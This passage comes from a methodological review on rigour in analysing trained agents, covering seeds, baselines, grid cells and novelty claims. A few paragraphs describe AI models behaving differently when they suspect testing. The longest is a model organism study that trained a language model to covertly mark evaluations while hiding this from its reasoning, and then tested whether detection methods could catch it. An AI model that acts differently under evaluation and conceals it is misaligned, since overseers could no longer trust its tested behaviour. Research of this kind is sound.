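| State b, no reward | B | A | A |

The habit matches the planner's pattern without predicting where either action leads, and it is rewarded more often than the simple learner. While a is the better state, a visit to a brings a reward 80% of the time, and a visit to b brings none 80% of the time. The habit therefore chooses A in 80% of trials. A is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and B with probability 0.32, so the habit receives a reward in about 61% of trials (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32).

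Checking whether earlier trials affect the agent's choices can expose this habit, because the habit depends only on the last trial, while the influence of past trials on a planner fades gradually. Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that passes this check. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and always makes the same choice when it judges a given state to be better. It earned about as much as the planner, and they could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each strategy to the choices and comparing the fits.

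Even the simple learner appeared to plan in the reduced task. The chance of an unusual transition followed by a reward is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 after a good choice and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after a bad one. Such trials therefore tend to follow bad choices, which the learner was less likely to repeat anyway. Adding a term for whether the choice was good removed this false sign of planning but does not reveal the habit.

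Changing the task's transitions is a better way to distinguish habits from planning. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) occasionally reversed them, so that A usually led to b. After such a reversal in the reduced task, the habit would still choose A in 80% of trials while state a was better, and its reward rate would fall from 61% to 39%. A planner could recover by learning the new transitions. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) uses a version in which a cue announces each reversal.

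Reinforcement learning agents may train for millions of trials, so they have many chances to learn such habits. If training includes announced reversals, an agent could learn a separate habit for each cue. A stronger test would introduce a new arrangement of transitions after training and measure how quickly the agent's choices adapt.

### Test cases, added objectives and baselines

The choice of test cases can also determine the result. For example, keeping only the chess puzzles that a network solved hid cases where it represented the solution but played another move. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. A language-model agent may also suspect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it does elsewhere.

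An auxiliary loss can create the structure that researchers later find. Huang, Singh and colleagues trained networks to report which of two numbers was larger. When the networks also had to report the size of the difference, they developed additional line attractors, which are rows of stable states that can store a continuous quantity. A researcher unaware of the extra objective might conclude that comparing two numbers requires all of these attractors. The position signal in ForageWorld likewise depended on an auxiliary loss. Comparing agents trained with and without the extra objective shows which findings depend on it.

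The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Goal Misgeneralization* used the invisible-coin baseline described earlier and found that agents trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see a coin placed elsewhere. For claims about planning, the baseline should be the best strategy that doesn't involve planning. In the reduced two-step task, the planner's 64.9% was well above the 50% expected from random choice, but the agent that only estimated which state was better did about as well.

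## Reproducibility across seeds, networks and laboratories

Even a well-designed experiment may describe only the one agent that the researchers happened to train. They can repeat the analysis in four ways, each of which supports a different claim:

| Analysis repeated on | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | This network has the property |
| A sibling agent from another training seed | This training procedure tends to produce the property |
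| An agent with another architecture (network design) | The property does not depend on one design |
| An agent trained on another task | The property is not specific to one task |

The first test is needed because many analyses include random steps of their own, such as training a sparse autoencoder. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn substantially different features. If a feature does not reappear, it may have been an accident of the first autoencoder, or the second autoencoder may represent the same region of activation space with different directions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trained autoencoders from five seeds on the activations of robot policies and found similar patterns over time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the comparison used the most stable features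 and a single episode.

The first test also requires the network's weights, since the code and the seed may not be enough to recreate them. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a robot simulator built to be deterministic, the learning curves of five PPO runs coincided when the runs shared a seed and spread out when five runs used different seeds. For other setups, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training can introduce randomness that fixing the seed does not remove.

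Some findings described earlier have passed one or more of these tests. The Sokoban network's path channels reappeared in networks trained with four more seeds, and a second group of researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on Leela using puzzles Leela had failed to solve.

### A preference that changes with the seed

The most thorough study of sibling agents started from another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In that experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered a yellow gem and a red line. Agents from several training runs usually went to the gem, which suggested that such agents learn colour rather than shape.

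Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. This erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

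They measured competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one acting at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. For a baseline, similar to the invisible coin in CoinRun, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes. An agent that pursues only one of the two objects should therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes.

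The first 100 agents differed only in their training seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, but several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agent receives colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. Against a black background, the tests would then look like this:

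| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

If agents choose the line whenever both objects are visible, an agent that relies on the green channel will seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second. The training task favours neither channel, so the channel an agent relies on can vary with the seed.

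To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56. This supports the explanation well but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. A more direct test would be to blank out one channel of an agent's input and check whether the agent could still find the line.

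One exception involved another 100 agents, which learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. Given a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that channel, they should all have chosen the line, but about half pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. In other tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is above the baseline for agents that simply ignore the other line. The researchers suggest that these agents may have treated the other line as a wall. If so, the agents that pursued the gem might also have avoided the yellow line because of its green component.

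The researchers then looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only Agent-439 was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

"One in 500" is only a rough rate for any one of these oddities, because a single case among 512 agents is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (a 95% interval). Unusual agents of some kind are more common. The researchers list ten among the 512, although they think one is a statistical artefact. They also searched many measurements for anything strange, which made them more likely to find something.

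### What a handful of seeds can rule out

Most studies of an agent's internals use far fewer seeds. If a trait occurs in a fraction p of training runs, the probability that n runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level after n runs without a case:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, this is 45%. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to a trait that occurs in one run in 500.

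| Seeds | Highest plausible rate after no cases | Chance of including a one-in-500 outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 64% |

Researchers would need about 1,500 seeds to have a 95% chance of including at least one such outlier. With five seeds, they can therefore learn something about what usually happens, but almost nothing about rare failures.

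The calculation also works in reverse. A trait found in all five agents tested could still be missing from up to 45% of runs. For the path channels, the figure is 53%, because researchers discovered them in the first network and only the other four count as tests. These are upper limits rather than estimates, and a good explanation of why training produces a trait can justify more confidence than the count alone.

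Detecting a small difference in average scores takes more seeds still. To compare two training methods at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, each needs about

n = 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of about 5 percentage points when training language models with reinforcement learning. Detecting a gain of 5 points would then take 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points would take 99.

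### Unstable scores

Researchers first encountered the problem in agents' scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, varying only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five, and the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be divided this way in 126 ways, so some divisions will produce sharply different groups by chance. But a researcher who compares two algorithms with five seeds each sees only one pair of groups, and may conclude that one algorithm is better when the difference is due to chance.

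Results also depended on the code. Three implementations of one algorithm, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on this task. Replication by another laboratory is valuable partly because it can expose such unstated differences.

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. By 2021, three to ten seeds were common. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games and estimated that reliable comparisons of median scores would need 50 to 100 runs. Because that many runs are too expensive for most laboratories, the team recommends reporting confidence intervals and averaging the middle half of the scores, which gives steadier results from few runs.

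A confidence interval for the average does not show how much individual agents differ. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents with each of two algorithms on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution, and others were skewed or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO agents failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. An experiment with five seeds would include no failed agents about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

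Researchers often study the internals of only the agents that perform well, as the odour-plume researchers did when they analysed the best five of 14. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that selecting seeds can bias reported scores. Such selection can also bias claims about mechanisms if successful agents solve the task differently from the rest.

### The grid-cell dispute

A finding can hold up when a network is retrained and still depend on the network's design. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that become active at locations arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the space an animal explores. They probably support path integration, the position tracking that ForageWorld's auxiliary loss encouraged.

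*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated arena. The training was supervised, with target outputs modelled on place cells, which are active at particular places, and head direction cells, which are active when the animal faces a particular direction. Of the 512 units in an intermediate layer, 129 developed grid-like activity. The researchers then retrained the network 100 times, an exceptionally strong test of reproducibility by the field's standards. On average, 23% of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

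They then built such a network into a reinforcement learning agent. The agent's policy received the layer's current activations and those recorded when the agent last reached the goal. When they replaced the stored activations with those for another location, the agent went there and circled the spot, although the goal was not there. This is good evidence that the agent used the layer to navigate, whether or not the grid pattern itself was essential.

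Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". But they reported that these units did not appear without regularisation such as dropout, which randomly silenced half of a layer's units at each timestep during training. All 100 retrained networks used dropout, so retraining could not show how general the result was.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the broader claim by training over 11,000 networks with different architectures, training algorithms and target outputs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted any network with at least one such unit and concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

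The target outputs made the most difference. Grids appeared when each target had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, but not when the targets were the network's coordinates or units with a simple bump of activity around one location. The width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. Even some targets of this general type rarely produced grids. In one search of 1,086 runs, only one run matched the best grid scores, and the two other runs with the same settings scored poorly.

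In reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) argued that hexagonal grids emerge exactly when earlier theory predicts they should. That theory, which the same group sets out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, requires non-negative activations and suitable target outputs. Both sides therefore accepted that the targets matter, and the remaining dispute was over whether choosing them amounted to building in the result.

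Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They examined new code from the other group, which produced square grids from simple bumps in a network similar to Banino's. Reducing dropout, or changing the learning rate or training algorithm, made the grids disappear without harming path integration. The two groups disagreed partly because they had tested different ranges of target width. In its reply, the other group had shown that grids were stable for widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres and found them fragile. Networks as large as those in the reply were just as fragile over the wider range.

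A replication by another laboratory also left the cause of grid-like units unclear. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found these units in networks that navigate by vision, given suitable training settings. They also found grid-like behaviour in networks without memory on non-spatial tasks. If such units appear without path integration, finding them in a network is weak evidence that path integration produced them.

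*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review by two researchers who developed one of the competing theories, gives a more favourable view. It concludes that networks reliably learn grids if they must track position, encode it precisely and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. It adds that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear.

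The review also raises two problems that retraining alone would not reveal. First, Banino's units may be no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. If so, 100 retrained networks could agree closely because the measure gives noise a similar score every time. Second, some later networks with realistic grids can track position without their grid units, relying instead on units with striped patterns of activity. A structure can therefore appear reliably across seeds without being the mechanism that solves the task.

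### What should match between siblings

Before testing a finding on sibling networks, researchers should decide what would count as the same finding. Channel 55 of the maze-solving network responds to cheese, but there is no reason to expect channel 55 of a sibling to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that abstract variables a task requires, such as position, are likely to recur across networks. They do not expect the same of individual units' responses, because a network can spread the same information over its units in many ways. Researchers should specify in advance whether they are predicting a unit, a set of directions or an algorithm, because otherwise they can always find some level at which the networks agree.

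Agents trained from different seeds may also differ internally because they behave differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that agreement between their representations can depend on the policies they learned. Comparing the agents on the same recorded observations removes differences in their input, but not this effect.

Agreement can also be partial. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one fixed sparse autoencoder to measure how training changed a language model's features. Across four training algorithms, the average correlation between the changes was 0.42. Two of the algorithms shared about 76% of their most suppressed features and about 44% of their most amplified ones. A claim about what this training suppresses would therefore be safer than one about what it amplifies.

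### Seeds, checkpoints and logs in current practice

Recent studies differ widely in how much of their work others can repeat. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) names its training seeds, releases its code, and archives 4.7 gigabytes of training records and checkpoints. It also labels its non-preregistered analyses as exploratory. Another laboratory could use this archive to run the first test on the original networks and the second on new ones.

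*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a study of agents trained under safety limits, lists the seeds for every experiment, most of which used three to ten. Settings, logs and evaluation data are due to be released once a venue accepts the paper, but the list of planned releases does not mention checkpoints. In five pairs of repeated runs, the return differed by up to 47%, so another laboratory that retrained these agents could not assume it had reproduced the original ones.

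Researchers may also train networks from several seeds without repeating a paper's main finding in each one. The ForageWorld study, for example, averaged its learning curves over five seeds, but a learning curve shows only that the networks earn similar rewards. To test a claim about memory or planning, researchers have to repeat the probes and interventions on each network and report the results separately.

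### The case for explaining one network

Some questions are about a single network. If a company installs the same checkpoint in every robot it sells, a correct explanation of how that checkpoint works is useful even if no network trained from another seed works the same way. A monitor that detects the checkpoint's failures does not have to work on other networks. Researchers would still need to check the explanation on new episodes, and again whenever the company retrained the policy.

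A single case can also refute a general claim. If one network trained without a world model learns to plan, then model-free training can produce planning, even if it rarely does. Agent-439 likewise shows that ordinary training can produce a competent agent with an unusual preference.

The argument does not extend to claims about what training usually produces. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of behaviour may be true of one checkpoint and fail after retraining with another seed. A general claim about what reinforcement learning agents learn needs evidence from agents trained with different seeds, and usually from other architectures and tasks as well.

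Agents trained with different seeds can also help researchers explain the original agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared 100 agents with different preferences and found that the choice between a red and a green line predicted the choice between a line and a gem. They could not have found this correlation with a single agent, which would have given them only one pair of preferences.

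## Judging whether a new analysis method adds to earlier work

Even when a finding reappears in hundreds of sibling agents, researchers may have already known it or been able to learn it with a simpler method. Papers on agent analysis often claim several kinds of novelty at once, and each kind needs its own evidence.

### Four kinds of contribution

| Contribution | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
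| New technique | Measuring how blurring part of an Atari screen changes the policy | It does better than existing techniques on the same agents and data |
| Known technique, new kind of agent | Reading a chess network layer by layer with the logit lens, a method from language models | The technique's assumptions hold for the new agent |
| New finding | A chess network ranks the winning move first, then drops it | Controls and replication rule out simpler explanations |
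| New environment | ForageWorld, with food patches that run out | It separates agents or hypotheses that existing environments do not |

Sandmann and colleagues gave evidence that the logit lens produces meaningful readings in chess by having the policies it read from different layers play each other. The method's success with language models could not have shown this.

A paper can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. Researchers can discover something entirely new with an ordinary linear probe, so the probe's age is no objection to the finding. When a paper uses a new technique to reach a surprising finding, an older technique might still have been enough.

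### A dispute over a foraging design

It can be hard to say whether even a simple design is new. In *R-learning in actor-critic model…* (2020), Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues studied mice that ran between two water ports. Each drop was 0.8 times the size of the previous one until the mouse switched ports and received a full-sized drop. In the usual version, the first drop was the same size throughout a session. In a version the researchers called novel, its size was drawn at random from 6, 12 or 18 microlitres after every switch.

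The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer objected that the design was not new, because Constantino and Daw had used random initial rewards in a 2015 study. The researchers replied that the earlier study had varied the initial reward only between blocks of trials. If the initial reward stays large for a whole block, the average reward also rises, and an animal could be responding to either. Drawing the initial reward at random separates the two effects.

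The published paper kept the phrase "novel reward schedule" and explained this difference. The explanation is more useful than the phrase because readers can check what a design separates without working out who was first.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The random drops also made it possible to test two explanations of when mice leave. Under the marginal value theorem, the threshold for leaving is the average reward for the whole environment. Shuvaev and colleagues proposed a "leaky" rule, in which the mouse compares the next drop with a running average that favours recent rewards:

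r̄ₜ = κ r̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − κ) rₜ

Here rₜ is the latest reward, and κ sets how slowly the mouse forgets. The researchers estimated κ at 0.87. If the running average is 8 microlitres when the mouse arrives, and switching costs nothing, the two rules give these results:

| First drop | Average at departure, leaky rule | First drop refused, leaky rule | First drop refused, fixed average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
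| 6 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

A large first drop raises the running average, so the mouse should leave at a higher threshold, and real mice did. The researchers also trained simulated agents with two learning rules. Both kinds of agent behaved like the mice when the first drop was fixed, but when the first drop was random, only agents trained with the rule that uses a running average did.

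This is good evidence for the leaky rule, but it is not a prediction of unseen behaviour. The researchers wrote in their reply that they arrived at the hypothesis because of how the mice behaved in the random version. They also compared the two rules using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The leaky rule did better by 67 points (±40), but the comparison used the same choices from which the researchers had estimated κ. A stricter test would keep κ at 0.87 and predict when the mice leave under a new schedule. Brown and Young's preference scores passed a similar test by predicting choices between pairs of objects that had been left out of the fit.

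Neural recordings did not help to choose between the explanations. Dopamine activity correlated about equally with the learning signals of the two kinds of simulated agent (0.52 and 0.51), because those signals were almost identical (a correlation of 0.96). Adding neural data to a behavioural study helps only if the rival explanations predict different neural activity.

### Beating a cheaper method

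Sparse autoencoders take more compute than linear probes. A researcher who has labels for a property can either look for autoencoder features that predict it or fit a probe to the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on language models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) summarises the result by saying that autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

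This result concerns properties that someone has already labelled. An autoencoder might still be worth the resources it requires if it helps researchers find candidate properties that nobody thought to label. To show this, researchers would have to count how many of these candidates are confirmed in later tests, and compare that number with the number from an exploratory method that requires fewer resources.

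Linear probes can also miss information that a more complex method could find. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to divide numbers modulo 97. The network answered correctly about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was correct only about 20% of the time. The activations contained the answer in a form that a weighted sum could not recover. A new method that recovered it would have passed this test, provided it also beat a small nonlinear probe.

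A fair comparison uses the same activations, labels and test episodes for both methods, and accounts for the number of features searched. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features, all unrelated to a yes-or-no property. On 100 examples, a typical feature will match the property about 50 times, but the best one will match it about 69 times by chance. Choosing the feature on one set of episodes and scoring it on another keeps this chance result from inflating the score.

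The result can also differ between parts of the same problem. In the Sokoban network, editing path channels redirected the agent far more often than editing with probes did, but the two methods were nearly equal for boxes.

### Recovering a known answer

Researchers rarely know how a trained agent works, so they cannot check whether an analysis of it is correct, but they can test the analysis method on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They treated the start-up phases of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

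| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling single transistors | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to pixel brightness | A few transistors track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | Each influences the other |
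| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes instructions |

In the first experiment, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 of the chip's 3,510 transistors mattered for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that many programs need, but an experimenter who did not know the chip could easily claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

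Several of the findings were correct, but together they did not explain how the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which an engineering student could explain. Jonas and Kording set no numerical standard for success, so their conclusion depends partly on what counts as understanding. The choice of experiment also contributed to the failure. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game.

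A processor is also unlike a trained network, so a method could fail on one and work on the other. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, planted a known answer in a trained network instead. They did this to test methods for detecting when a language model recognises that it is being evaluated but does not mention this in its written reasoning.

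The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. They used the sign in the final answer as a label for whether the model had recognised the evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes and 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words. They also tried Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all of these on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. None reliably predicted whether an answer would contain the sign.

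This failure is evidence against the methods only to the extent that the sign is a good label. The sign should appear more often when the prompt states that the interaction is an evaluation. In one set of harmful requests, its rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3%, but in a set of tasks that tempt a model to misbehave as an agent, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The sign therefore seems to miss many cases in which the model was told directly that it was being evaluated. The extra training may also have changed how the network encodes evaluation, which would put methods built on the original model at a disadvantage.

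### Letting someone do something new

An analysis can also show its value by letting people do something they could not do before. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (*PNAS*, 2025), Schut and colleagues had four grandmasters solve chess positions, study AlphaZero's play in examples of the extracted concepts, and then solve new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

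Improvement in all four people is encouraging but weak evidence. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice, or seeing any strong AlphaZero moves, might also have helped. A comparison group could study equally good AlphaZero moves chosen without the concepts, which would show how much the extracted concepts add.

A new analysis method's contribution is easier to judge when it leads to an engineering improvement. After finding that routes faded as they grew longer, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the Sokoban network's weights, and it solved a board far larger than any in its training. A simpler method, trial and error, could have led someone to the same change without knowledge of path channels, but the analysis gave the researchers a reason to try it.

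### ForageWorld's toolkit

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they contribute a new environment, a finding about planning and a reusable "toolkit" for analysing agents. The toolkit matches six topics, such as memory span and planning horizon, with methods for studying them.

The individual methods are established, and the researchers say they adapted them from neuroscience and ethology. They segmented the agents' paths with an existing software package, and their regressions and linear probes are standard. Combining behavioural and neural analysis was not new either. Wispinski and colleagues had already compared the behaviour and neural activity of recurrent foraging agents with animal data, in a study that the ForageWorld paper does not cite.

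The combination was most useful for agents trained without the position-predicting loss, because the probes suggested why these agents did worse in large arenas. The reward curves could not have shown the reason, although a researcher who had just removed that loss might have guessed it.

In their 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' strategies as "recoverable only using neuroscience-inspired analysis tools". To support "only", they would need to apply other methods to the same records and show that those methods fail to recover the strategies. Some findings probably don't require these tools. The exploratory loops, for instance, are visible in a simple plot of the agent's path.

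A more serious problem is that the toolkit measures how far ahead an agent plans by how far ahead a probe can decode its position. An agent that tends to keep moving in the same direction could therefore appear to plan ahead even if it doesn't.

It would help to test the toolkit on an agent known not to plan. *The Animal-AI Environment* compared trained agents with a hand-written rule, and ForageWorld could use such a rule as a control. Researchers could write a forager that wanders with realistic persistence, train a recurrent network to imitate it, and apply the toolkit to that network. If the toolkit detected planning there, its results for the original agents would be weak evidence that they plan.

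Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different check, arguing that finding behaviour and neural activity like those of foraging animals would validate the tools. But Jonas and Kording, whom they cite, found rhythms in the microprocessor that resembled brain activity yet revealed little about how it worked. A method can therefore produce animal-like results without identifying the mechanism.

The researchers have reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. They present the methods as adaptations, and they point out that reinforcement learning has no standard way to compare agents' behaviour across tasks. Without one, it is useful to assemble known methods and release the code, which others can use to run the missing comparisons.

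Their claim that the approach is general has less support. The article says the approach transfers readily to other recurrent networks, while the paper lists its focus on PPO agents as a limitation. Berg's study of related agents with another type of recurrent network gives the claim some support, but it also used a foraging task. Applying the toolkit to an unrelated task would be a better test.

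### A checklist for readers

1. Does the paper claim a new technique, a new application, a new finding or a new environment, and does its evidence fit that claim?
2. What can it distinguish that the closest earlier study could not?
3. What is the cheapest method that might have found the same thing, such as a plotted path or a linear probe, and did the researchers try it on the same data?
4. Did they choose features, layers and settings on different data from the data they used for the reported scores?
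5. Has the method recovered an answer that researchers already knew, and does it give a negative result when the property is absent?
6. Does the explanation predict behaviour that the researchers had not seen when they proposed it?
7. Can anyone now repair, control or learn something that they could not before, and would trial and error have worked as well?
8. If the paper calls its method general, on how many unrelated tasks and types of agent did the researchers test it?
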